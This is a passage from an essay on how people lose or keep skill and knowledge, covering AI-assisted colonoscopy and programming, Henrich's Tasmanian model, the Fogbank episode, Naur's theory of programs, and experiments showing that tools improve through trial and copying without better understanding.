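That is six fewer patients in every hundred, a loss that could matter a great deal to them. It is less certain that the software caused the decline, because nobody randomly assigned which doctors would get it or when. Something else may have changed over the same months, such as the season or the kind of patients who came. The second set of examinations also included only those that doctors still did without the software, and these patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

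A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) of at least five millimetres. Less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 39.5 per cent while they used it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better than their rate before. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent, with no significant change.

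Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors were alternating between examinations with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If doctors search the screen less actively because they expect a marker to appear, that habit may fade once they stop using the software for good. Earlier research gives this some support, since doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on.

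A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. People who don't rely on a tool would lose little skill from using it. The results of the two studies may also be compatible. In Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 47. Among experienced doctors in Norway the odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24 per cent or risen by 12. These ranges overlap, though the two teams counted different things. Together, the studies give reason to worry that experts become less attentive while they work with such a tool, but very little evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

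### AI as a substitute for practice or a complement to it

Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few months, and people build serious skill over years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers over such a period, beginning from a simple model. Let *e* be the effort that a learner puts into practice and *a* the amount of AI they use. Their skill without AI, *z*, depends on both:

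*z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), with *L*(0, *a*) = 0.

Yao assumes that AI makes each hour of effort more productive, but that a learner who makes no effort acquires no skill, however much AI they use. In an invented example, suppose skill is *z* = *e*(1 + *a*), where *e* is hours of effort and *a* is 0.2 with AI and 0 without it. Ten hours of practice then produce 12 units of skill with AI and 10 without it. A learner who lets the AI solve every problem has *e* = 0 and gains no skill, though they may submit the same working programs as a learner who practiced. Yao calls AI a complement to practice when the learner makes the effort and a substitute when they don't.

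Yao used data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem, and seldom trying again within half an hour of a failure. Programmers who paste in generated solutions might well show this pattern, because the solutions often work and the programmers can't easily fix them when they don't.

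Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on the pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points; the average gain was about 300. There was no clear relationship among users who had reached the elite contests. In the university contest, among competitors who had started after AI coding tools appeared, those whose habits had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved; the average was 4.8.

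Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who have used it as a substitute, so most of those who get through used it as a complement. This fits the results, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The habits did not change sharply when ChatGPT appeared. The difference between newer and older users was greatest on fairly hard problems, not on the easy ones where AI was most likely to be right first time, so the pattern may partly reflect something other than AI. The university result is based on 67 newer competitors. More of the elite users had stopped practising, which could by itself have hidden a relationship in their group. Yao fairly describes the contrast in ratings as suggestive.

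In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), which Yao also describes, all the lawyers who had AI drafted better while using it. In a later task without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. The juniors' scores were more often either poor or good, as if some had learned from the tool and others had relied on it instead of learning.

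### Which uses preserve understanding

People can use automated tools and preserve their understanding if they still do the part of the work that teaches them. This means trying a problem before asking for help, asking for a hint or an explanation rather than a solution, and fixing their own errors. It can also mean having the AI judge their work. In an experiment that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. Chess players have trained in a similar way for decades, playing against a computer and finding their own moves.

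But more struggle is not always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also in Fan's review, students given only prompts to reflect on their work often failed to act on them. When the AI told students what to change, their odds of revising were about three times as high. Beginners may need some direction before they have anything to practise.

The evidence is strongest where researchers controlled the design of the tool, as with the hints in the mathematics trial. Advice to individual users rests mostly on observing how people chose to use the tools. Still, following it takes little extra time for someone who wants to learn. The programmers who asked only about concepts needed two and a half minutes more than those who delegated everything. Someone who will never need the skill again loses little by delegating it.

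Debugging is harder to give up, because people need it to check what an AI has written. They have to notice that a program is wrong, explain the fault and repair it, and tests of the finished code will not do all of that for them. Yet people with an assistant fell furthest behind in debugging, and those who repeatedly asked it to fix their faults scored lowest. A company that has its new programmers delegate the code and then supervise the tool gives them the same job as Bainbridge's operator, but without that operator's years of hands-on practice.

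## How a group loses knowledge that no member practises

A company can get by when one programmer loses the ability to debug, as long as a colleague still has it and can teach it. The company loses the ability only when nobody there has it. This can happen without anyone forgetting anything, if the people who can debug retire before anyone has learned it from them.

Writing knowledge down preserves only part of it, because records leave things out. Suppose a baker retires and leaves a recipe book to a successor. In one recipe, the baker says to knead the dough until it feels right, which helps only someone who has already kneaded a lot of dough. Recognising that feel is a tacit skill, which people can use without being able to put it fully into words. In another, the baker says to hold back half the salt but gives no reason, so the successor can't tell whether it is safe to skip the step.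 In a third, the baker allows two hours for the dough to rise but doesn't mention the temperature, having always worked in a warm kitchen. In a cooler kitchen, two hours is too short. A more careful baker could have explained the salt and tried to describe the dough, but couldn't have written down a condition they had never noticed.

### Henrich's model of a shrinking population

If records are incomplete, a group can keep some of its knowledge only if people learn it from one another. The anthropologist Henrich modelled how the number of learners affects which knowledge survives in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

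In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount *a*, because they see only part of what the expert does and misunderstand some of it. But their results vary, with a spread *b*, and a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the most skilled of these learners.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards high skill. The best of *N* results from this curve is on average *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the typical one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since the typical result is *a* below the old expert, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by an average of

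−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

While *N* stays the same, the group's average stays a constant distance behind its best member, so it changes by the same amount. Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel out, which happens when ln *N* = *a*/*b* − 0.577. The group therefore needs more than

*N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

learners to keep improving, and with fewer it gets worse.

If *a* is 7 and *b* is 1, *N*\* is about 616. With 1,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.48 per generation, and with 500 it falls by 0.21. If the skill is slightly harder, with *a* at 8, the group needs about 1,674 learners to keep average skill from falling. A group of 4,000 would improve at both skills. If it shrank to 1,000, it would keep improving at the easier skill, though more slowly, and would begin to lose the harder one.

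Variation among learners helps the group, because if they all make the same mistake, none of them will be better than the expert. *N* counts only the people who learn the skill. A town of 10,000 people with six apprentice bakers has an *N* of six for baking.

### The Tasmanian case and its critics

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People arrived there about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot from Australia, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.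 Over the same period, stone tools became somewhat finer.

Henrich argues that isolation left Tasmania with too few learners to sustain the harder skills but enough to sustain the easier ones. He estimates that it had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill when Europeans arrived. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any Tasmanian skill, so nobody can say whether 1,000 learners were too few to sustain one. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) takes a similar view and adds that small isolated societies also invent less.

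One objection is that the Tasmanians gave up tools they didn't need. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied to Henrich in 2006 that their technology may have been adequate for their circumstances. Henrich had already compared them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place and hunted many of the same animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. There were at least twice as many of them, and they had kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to attribute everything the Tasmanians lacked to climate, but the two societies may have differed in many ways besides the number of learners.

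Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, population size did not affect skill when children copied only a parent or when everyone copied the most common behaviour. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. He calculated that if people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. But his equation implies that learning from parents causes no loss on average, which is odd in a model of losses caused by copying.

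Bone tools are a bigger problem for Henrich's model, in which the hardest skills should be lost first. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. The two sides disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude. Tests in other societies have also gone against the model. Of eight studies that weighed population size against at least one rival explanation, only two found that larger populations had more complex technology.

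Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people can make up for a lack of talent by practising more, as specialists do. By Henrich's formula, six apprentice bakers could keep up a skill only if *a*/*b* were below about 2.4. They could meet that condition by training for years with a master who corrects them, because they would then copy accurately and *a* would be small. So the number of learners probably matters less than Henrich thought, and the quality of their training matters more. Both sides agree that a group loses a skill if nobody learns it.

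### Fogbank

In the 1980s the United States made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. The government later closed the plant and dismantled most of it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish some of them and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

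NNSA reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, the new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warheads needed an impurity that the old material had contained. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, an editorial for software developers, explains that modern cleaning methods had removed the impurity from the ingredients, and that engineers spent months finding the cause. They then changed the process to put the impurity back.

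It is less clear what the original makers knew. Popular retellings, such as the one on the website Historic Mysteries, imply that they did not know the impurity mattered. This is a reasonable guess, because a team working from the records would presumably have kept an impurity listed as essential. But the makers might have known and never written it down, or the record might have been lost. Either way, the old recipe depended on a condition that its readers could not find in it, like the warmth of the baker's kitchen.

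How to prevent such a loss depends on whether the makers knew about the impurity. If they did, someone could have interviewed them before they retired. Weapons laboratories were doing this by the mid-1990s, when the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported on a project to record know-how that scientists had passed down since the Second World War. If the makers did not know, they would have had to vary the process before the plant closed to find out which conditions it depended on.

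In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denies that it ever lost the recipe, but says that closing the plant and losing experienced staff made it harder to start again. This denial is hard to reconcile with the title of the laboratory's own article, which NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* gives as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

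Management was also at fault. The new plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning the process, and the agency had interrupted its experiments in a small pilot plant to spend the money elsewhere. According to GAO, the refurbished warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the plant. The trouble cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute material. The engineers could recover only because they could test the new batches and see that something was wrong. People who lose knowledge and have no such test may not discover the loss until the product fails in use.

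### Programs whose authors have left

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's text does not preserve everything its programmers know, even though, unlike a recipe, it contains every instruction the machine carries out. In his view, programmers produce a theory as well as a text. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the task in the world and why it is written as it is, and can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Having the theory is close to understanding as judged by performance, since it involves explaining a program and changing it successfully when conditions change.

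Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. A second group wanted to extend it and received its full text, its documentation and advice from the original programmers. The second group still repeatedly proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already offered and would have damaged that structure. The original programmers spotted the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fit the existing structure. After other programmers had worked on the compiler for some years without this guidance, the original structure was still visible but useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. He thought a new team could not rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised such teams to consider rewriting the program from scratch.

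Programmers' experience with the "year 2000" problem partly supports him. Many old programs stored only two digits of the year, and Desmond recalls that ageing programmers came out of retirement to work on billions of lines of mostly forgotten code. But strangers have also revived programs without such help. Nintendo published the game *Super Mario 64* in 1996 but did not release its source code, the version that programmers read and write. By 2019, fans had reconstructed readable source code from the machine instructions in the game cartridge. The next year, others used it to make a version that ran on ordinary computers, which the original was not designed to do.

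The fans could check their work unusually well by translating the reconstructed code back into machine instructions and comparing the result with the original, byte by byte. A match showed that their code did the same thing, but not why Nintendo's programmers had written it that way. The fans had to work out what the parts were for before they could change them safely, so Naur was right that people need a theory of a program to modify it well, but wrong, or at least too strict, in thinking that newcomers can't build one from the program itself. However, this is a famous success with many enthusiastic volunteers, and nobody has counted the programs that strangers tried to revive and gave up on.

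In 2019, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain described a related problem he called intellectual debt, which people incur when they discover that something works before they know why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could convincingly explain how it relieved pain. Such a gap in understanding may do no harm for a long time, and scientists often fill it later. Zittrain worried that machine learning produces answers without explanations so quickly that intellectual debt accumulates, and that people combine these answers in ways nobody can predict.

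If Fogbank's makers did not know about the impurity, they had a debt of this kind, and it became a problem when someone changed the cleaning method. The game's fans had a different debt, a working program that none of them could explain, and they learned how it worked by studying it. Both groups still had something to study and a way to tell whether they had got it right. Intellectual debt is most dangerous where these are missing, or where nobody has a reason to do the work.

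### Whether AI reduces what everyone can draw on

A group can also lose knowledge by failing to replace what goes out of date, and some economists fear that AI will have this effect. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which people produce shared knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, it helps the patient but adds nothing to that knowledge. As doctors make less effort, the shared knowledge deteriorates, and so does the AI's advice, which depends on it.

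The key assumption is how sharply people cut their effort. Suppose 100 doctors each add one unit of knowledge a year and a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year. The stock settles at 1,000 units, where the 100 new units balance the 100 lost. If AI leads the doctors to cut their effort by a fifth, the stock eventually falls to 800, which is a loss but not a collapse. If they cut it by nine-tenths, the stock falls to 100. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses that in the full model, too, collapse happens only if people cut their effort a great deal once AI meets their immediate needs. If the AI's advice got worse, doctors would also have a reason to think for themselves again, provided they were still able to.

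Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) gives a similar warning for different reasons. He assumes that AI mostly returns common views and leaves out rare ones, and that people use it because it is cheaper than looking further. In his standard simulation, making AI content 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they were with no discount. People who know that rare information is valuable may still look for it, which reduces the harm. Both results are calculated from assumptions, and neither measures how much people have actually cut back.

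*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about whether experts can still train their successors. It examines Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and change) under volunteer mentors. Some of the newcomers later become mentors. The researchers, three of whom work at Google, read the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers.

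Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding by their work, but AI has made that work a less reliable guide. One mentor accepted an applicant with a good written proposal, then found that they couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an answer written by AI. Mentors responded by checking more. One said that contributors submitted 5,000 lines of code at a time and expected a review within two days, and another estimated that reviews took 20 to 30 per cent longer when a contributor disclosed using AI. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

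AI also saved mentors some time. One used it to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions quickly, and others used it to summarise changes or catch simple faults before a human review. But mentors still had to judge whether a newcomer understood the code.

If mentors leave faster than newcomers replace them, projects will lose people who hold what Naur called the theory of their programs. The study does not show that this is happening across the programme. Xing and colleagues did not interview newcomers or test what they had learned, and mentors with complaints may have written to the mailing list more often than those without.

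Some of the organisations banned AI for particular kinds of work, but mentors found it nearly impossible to prove that someone had used it. Others allowed it as long as contributors understood what they submitted. Mentors could check this by asking why a contributor had chosen a solution and how they had tested it, which also gave the mentors a chance to teach. Since a contributor can also get AI to write the explanation, one organisation asked applicants to share their screens and write code while the mentors watched.

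## Improving a tool by trial, selection and copying

People who have forgotten, or never knew, the reasons behind a practice can sometimes still improve it. A baker who inherits a recipe without explanations can put more salt in one batch and less in another, taste both loaves, write the better amount into the recipe and pass it on to an apprentice, without either of them knowing what salt does to dough.

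Researchers disagree about how much of human technology people developed by trial, selection and copying. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, some think people could make bows, houses and kayaks because they are unusually good at planning and working out causes. Others think even a bow is too intricate for one person to have thought out, and that people arrived at it through small changes over many generations.

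### How keeping the best raises the score

The baker varies the recipe, measures the result, keeps the version that scores best and passes it on. Selection means keeping and copying the best-scoring versions, whether or not anyone knows why they do well. The baker only needs to be able to tell which loaf is better and make it again.

A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that every trial is a blind guess, and that its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single guess scores 0.5 on average. The chance that *n* guesses all score below some value *x* is *x*ⁿ, and it follows that the best of them scores on average

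*n* / (*n* + 1).

On average, *n* scores divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, with one gap above the best score. The best of 5 trials therefore scores 5/6, or 0.83, on average. If five people make 5 trials each and each passes on the best result so far, the last person has the best of 25 trials, which averages 25/26, or 0.96. If each person started afresh, the last person's best score would average 0.83, the same as the first's, so the whole gain comes from copying.

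Each record is harder to beat than the one before. The sixth guess has one chance in six of beating the first five, and the twenty-sixth has one in 26. It takes 99 guesses to bring the average best guess up to 0.99.

Copying also lets people change one part of a good version and leave the rest alone. Suppose that a tool has ten parts, each with its own random score between 0 and 1, and that the tool's score is their average. Someone who makes 21 complete tools at random and keeps the best can expect a score of about 0.67. Someone else makes one tool and uses the other 20 trials to replace each part twice, keeping a replacement only if it improves the tool. Every part is then the best of three, so the expected score is 0.75. This works because each part's score in the example is independent of the other parts, which is often untrue of real tools.

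### Faster wheels without better predictions

Caldwell and Millen showed that something like this happens with real people. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes how they asked groups to make paper aeroplanes, or towers of spaghetti and modelling clay, and kept replacing members with newcomers. Later planes flew further and later towers were taller, although a new person made each one.

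In 2019 Maxime Derex and his colleagues published an experiment that measured performance and understanding separately. French students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Weights near the axle give the wheel a low moment of inertia, so it takes less effort to set spinning. Placing the top and downhill weights further out than the others moves the centre of mass up and forward, so gravity helps to start the wheel turning. This also raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise.

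Each student had five trials, and the next student could see the last two arrangements and their speeds. There were 14 chains of five students. The researchers paid students according to the speed of their own wheels and of the next student's, to encourage them to pass on good arrangements.

On their last trial, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour (about 29 seconds per metre), and the fifth students averaged 145.7 (about 25 seconds). The fastest possible wheel could reach about 154, so the gap between the students' average and the maximum shrank by roughly seven-tenths over four handovers.

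After their trials, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. They could also answer that there was no difference, so random guessing would average 3.3 right. The first students averaged 4.60 and the fifth 4.47, each plus or minus almost a point. The last students predicted no better than the first, although their wheels were much faster.

Derex's team ran another 14 chains in which students also left a written theory of up to 340 characters about what made the wheel fast. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Understanding again hardly changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than the last students in the chains without theories.

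Most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 read about inertia only, 17 about the centre of mass only, 18 about something irrelevant, and only six about both properties. Students who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They then did better on questions about inertia, and worse on questions about the centre of mass, than students without a theory. Those who had read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern.

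The likely reason is that a theory limited what students tried, and therefore what they could observe. Some students without a theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they also understood one property better than the other. Because there were only two properties, knowing more about one made up for knowing less about the other. Derex and his colleagues doubt that this would hold for a tool with many properties, where a theory about one could distract people from the others.

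### What the students did understand

The test shows that understanding did not have to grow for the wheels to get faster, but not that people with no understanding could have done as well. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding of causes is still an understanding, and that learners do not tinker at random. The students' choices support his point, since they tended to put the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or towards the upper right, where it helps. Derex's team agrees that these intuitions sped up the improvement.

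Other researchers have questioned whether understanding did not improve. François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and found that people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better, even when they inherited nothing from others. In a later experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, people passed on only partial or degraded information. Both the wheels and people's understanding of them still improved, and the chains of participants moved towards similar solutions, perhaps because people were working out the missing information for themselves.

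Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, think the prediction test was at fault. They ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, in 18 chains, and scored the written theories from 0 to 4. Over the first four generations the theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were related to neither theory scores nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues point out that people had practised building wheels, but in the test they had to compare wheels that someone else had built.

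This is a fair criticism, but better theories do not clearly prove better understanding. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory and could have copied its good parts, just as people copied good wheels. Someone who can write a sound sentence about inertia may also be unable to tell which of two wheels will win.

Interviews with bow makers among the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who live partly by hunting, give some support to Derex's side. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a notice of a study of what Hadza hunters know about bow design, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, an undated manuscript by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, describes the bow makers' understanding of what makes a bow efficient as limited. But today's bow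 makers inherited a design that already worked, so interviews with them cannot show how much the people who developed it understood.

### An experiment with nothing to understand

If performance and understanding rise together, either could cause the other. Saral and colleagues therefore varied whether there was anything to understand. They ran two online experiments with 450 people each. Both had three conditions, with 30 chains of five people in each condition. Every person had five trials and could earn up to 40 pence per trial.

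One group set the weights of a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group set four sliders, with no mention of a wheel, and received the payoff that the matching wheel would have earned. A third group set the same sliders, but the computer had assigned the wheel's payoffs to the settings at random. In the third group, repeating a setting always earned the same amount, so people could keep a good setting once they found it, but its payoff didn't help them predict the payoff of any other setting.

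| What people adjusted | What determined the payoff | Rise per generation, first experiment | Rise per generation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a visible wheel | Physics of the wheel | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |
| Unlabelled sliders | Physics of the wheel | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| Unlabelled sliders | Chance | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |

Payoffs rose from one generation to the next even in chains where the payoff for each setting was assigned at random. These chains are probably as close as real people will get to the idealised case of blind guesses, and the participants could not have raised the payoffs by secretly understanding the device. They did know that a higher payoff was better and that a setting would pay the same again. The improvement was small, at about 5 pence over the four handovers.

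In the first experiment, people with meaningful sliders, which gave them real causes to learn about, earned about 11 pence more per trial than those with random ones (plausible range 7 to 15). Part of this lead was accidental, because people like symmetrical settings and tried them early. A symmetrical wheel always rolled and earned 22.6 pence on average, while a lopsided one rolled only about a third of the time and earned 8.4 pence.

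In their second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight twice as heavy as the others and rewarded participants for wheels that rolled slowly but still reached the bottom. Under these conditions, symmetry brought no special advantage. People with meaningful sliders had a smaller but still clear lead of about 4 pence, most of which they gained in the first three generations. After that, a rough idea of where the best settings lay helped less, because many nearby settings produced wheels that did not roll at all. The lead lasted in the first experiment, where settings near the best ones were less likely to fail.

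Knowing that they were adjusting a wheel made no measurable difference to people's final arrangements. Those who knew began with more sensible arrangements, but those with unlabelled sliders ended with similar ones just by noticing which changes helped.

The idealised case suggests another reason why partial understanding helps most at the start. Suppose someone knows enough to avoid the worse half of the versions, so every guess scores between 0.5 and 1. The best of 5 guesses then averages 0.92. Someone guessing blindly would need 11 trials to match that. After 25 trials each, the informed person averages 0.98 and the person guessing blindly averages 0.96, so repeated trials have made up for most of the lack of understanding.

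People can also improve a tool by thinking, without selecting between versions. Infobae's *Funcionalidad vs. belleza* (2026) describes an experiment in which 600 people in the Czech Republic and Cameroon designed objects on a tablet. The researchers 3D-printed the objects and rolled them down a ramp, and each new group started from the previous group's designs. The objects became faster whether or not the researchers discarded the slowest ones. *The shape of the cultural transmission of shapes*, apparently a preprint of the same study, attributes the gain to individual innovation over three generations. The researchers infer that people grasped the principle and improved the designs in their heads. That is plausible for rolling objects, which everyone has handled since childhood, but people would find it harder with an unfamiliar tool.

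### What selection needs in order to work

People can improve something they do not understand only if they can see how well each version works, try new versions without much effort or expense, copy the better ones accurately, and notice any harms in time to affect which version they keep.

The wheel was scored by its time in seconds, so people could not disagree about the result. In the Czech and Cameroonian experiment, people also designed objects to look attractive, and other participants judged them, but these objects did not improve. According to Infobae, judges compared each object with similar ones, and no one idea of beauty prevailed over the others. A score can also be too noisy to help. A farmer who plants one kind of seed this year and another the next can't tell from two years' results whether the seed or the weather made one harvest better.

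Trials have to be cheap because most of them fail. A bad wheel cost a student a few euros at most, but an engineer can't build 24 bridges that collapse to find the right thickness for one. Engineers who train neural networks also depend on cheap trials, since a computer can score an enormous number of small changes that nobody has to understand. Trials also add less as the tool improves. In the idealised case, the sixth guess raises the average best score by 0.024 and the twenty-sixth by 0.0014, so a trial that was worth its cost early on may not be later.

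Copying preserves an improvement after the person who found it has gone. In laboratory studies, tools improve more reliably when people can teach or talk to their successors, according to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*. But biases in learning and memory can distort what people pass on, as Thompson and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*. In Henrich's model, a group may lose skills faster than it improves them if copies are poor and there are few learners.

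How much copying people need depends on what they can work out for themselves. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, suggests that someone who finds a simple tool may be able to infer how it was made, but that this becomes implausible when the finished object doesn't show how it was made. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* notes that some researchers doubt whether faithful copying is necessary. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* rejects the contrast between the two, arguing that people need some causal understanding even to reproduce what they see someone do with a tool. A slider setting is an extreme case because anyone can copy its four numbers exactly, whereas someone copying a potter's movements has to judge which of them matter.

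### Manioc and the step that seems useless

Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when the root is crushed. Henrich has described how women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the starch and fibre from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Grating starts releasing the cyanide, and the washing, waiting and baking help remove it. The women learn the procedure from their elders and, as *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes, do not know why its steps work.

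Suppose one cook gets tired of waiting and just boils the roots. Boiling can remove the bitter taste and enough of the poison to prevent immediate illness, so as far as she can tell, the shorter recipe is better because it saves two days. Neighbours who copy whatever seems to work best will then adopt her recipe.

The remaining cyanide harms people slowly. Those who eat badly processed manioc for months or years can develop thyroid disease and nerve damage, and some permanently lose the use of their legs. By then the cook has made hundreds of meals from the short recipe, and has little reason to connect them with an illness that could have many other causes. She has made the recipe worse by varying it, measuring the results, and keeping and passing on the version that seemed better.

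Copying the old manioc procedure exactly, including the steps that seem pointless, protects the women who follow it. But people who copy everything also preserve steps that really are pointless and miss real improvements. Nobody recorded how the safe procedure came about. Households that prepared their manioc more thoroughly may have stayed healthier and attracted more imitators, but selection of this kind would have involved a great deal of illness.

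Exact copying also fails when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique worked before they can adapt it to new materials or a new environment. A cook who moves to a place with little water has to decide whether she can wash the pulp less and leave it longer. If she knows the process is meant to remove a poison, she at least knows to check whether the new method still removes it.

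The cook would not need to understand the whole process to check it. A simple chemical test can detect cyanide in prepared manioc within about a day. With that test she could safely try shorter recipes, because she could measure the cyanide before anyone ate instead of waiting months for harm to appear. But someone has to know that cyanide is the danger before anyone would think to measure it.

### Getting stuck

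Even with a reliable score, selection can also stop improving a tool long before it is as good as it could be. This usually happens because the tool's parts depend on one another. Saral and colleagues give the example of a bow maker who adjusts the string to make the arrow faster, but the change also makes the bow vibrate more, so it shoots worse overall.

Suppose a bow with thin limbs and a light string scores 5. Thicker limbs alone break the string, and the score falls to 2. A heavier string alone slows the arrow, and the score falls to 4. Both changes together make a much more powerful bow, which scores 9. A bow maker who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will reject both changes and stay at 5. The original bow is a local best, meaning that no small change improves it although a better version exists.

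More trials of one change at a time won't help. The bow maker could try changes in pairs, but a bow with 30 possible changes has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Understanding is most useful at this point, because someone who knows that strong limbs break light strings can go straight to the right pair.

A partial understanding of a tool can keep people from improving it further. The students who inherited a theory about inertia built good compact wheels but seldom looked for the further gain from shifting the centre of mass. Derex told Scientific American that such students "get stuck with a partially correct solution", so teaching may sometimes hold back later improvement. In later work with the same wheel, inherited theories narrowed what people tried, whether or not the theories were correct.

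A large group is more likely to get past a local best, particularly if its members do not all copy the same person. Bow makers in separate valleys may get stuck on different designs, and a traveller who sees both can carry the better one home. This may be why the review of laboratory studies finds more cumulative improvement in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected. The chains in the wheel experiments had one person per generation, so a good arrangement was lost if that person failed to pass it on. In Saral and colleagues' experiments, later participants often began with worse settings than they had inherited.

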